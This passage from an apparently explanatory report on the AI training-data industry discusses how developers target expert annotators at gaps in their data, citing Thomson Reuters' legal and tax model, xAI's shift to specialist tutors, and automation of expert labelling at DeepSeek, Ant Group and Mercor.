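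None of these checks helps much if the experts spend their time on things the model already knows. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells information to lawyers and accountants, adapted an open Qwen model to legal, tax and journalistic work. The team steered its experts towards subjects thinly covered in the existing training data. If the data already contained thousands of questions about ordinary contracts and few about shipping insurance, for example, another contract question would add little, however well a lawyer wrote it.

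The model's average score rose from 73.3 to 78.4 on legal tests and from 81.9 to 85.1 on tax tests. The team also changed many other parts of the training, so these gains don't measure what the experts contributed. Thomson Reuters put the total cost of development, including expert pay, staff and computing, at about $40 million, and the cost of the final training run at less than $450,000. Because so much of the budget went on research and preparation, it makes sense to be selective about what experts are asked to write.

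### From generalists to specialists, and to fewer hours per task

Developers have moved from general annotators towards specialists. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, the company behind Grok, had dismissed about 500 general annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team. xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS.

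This fits the evidence that AI models replaced ordinary annotators first. In 2023, Lee and colleagues found AI labels as good as ordinary human ones for summaries, so a developer had little reason to keep paying generalists for that kind of judgement. xAI's hiring of specialists doesn't prove that they improve models, since the company may have expected a benefit without having measured one.

Automation is also reducing the expert work per task. At DeepSeek, AI models replaced mathematicians in labelling proofs, and Ant Group reused its physicians' corrections for thousands of questions the physicians had never seen.

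So far this hasn't visibly shrunk the market. PYMNTS notes that LinkedIn ranks data annotator as the fourth-fastest-growing job in the United States, and Mercor now sells to ordinary companies that adapt open models as well as to the leading AI developers. Total spending can grow while each task needs fewer expert hours, if customers keep finding new tasks. The reports of cancelled projects and falling pay aren't good evidence of automation. A client may have changed its plans, and Mercor can offer less because so many people are looking for work. But Mercor is automating its own operations, and Foody writes that the company already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.
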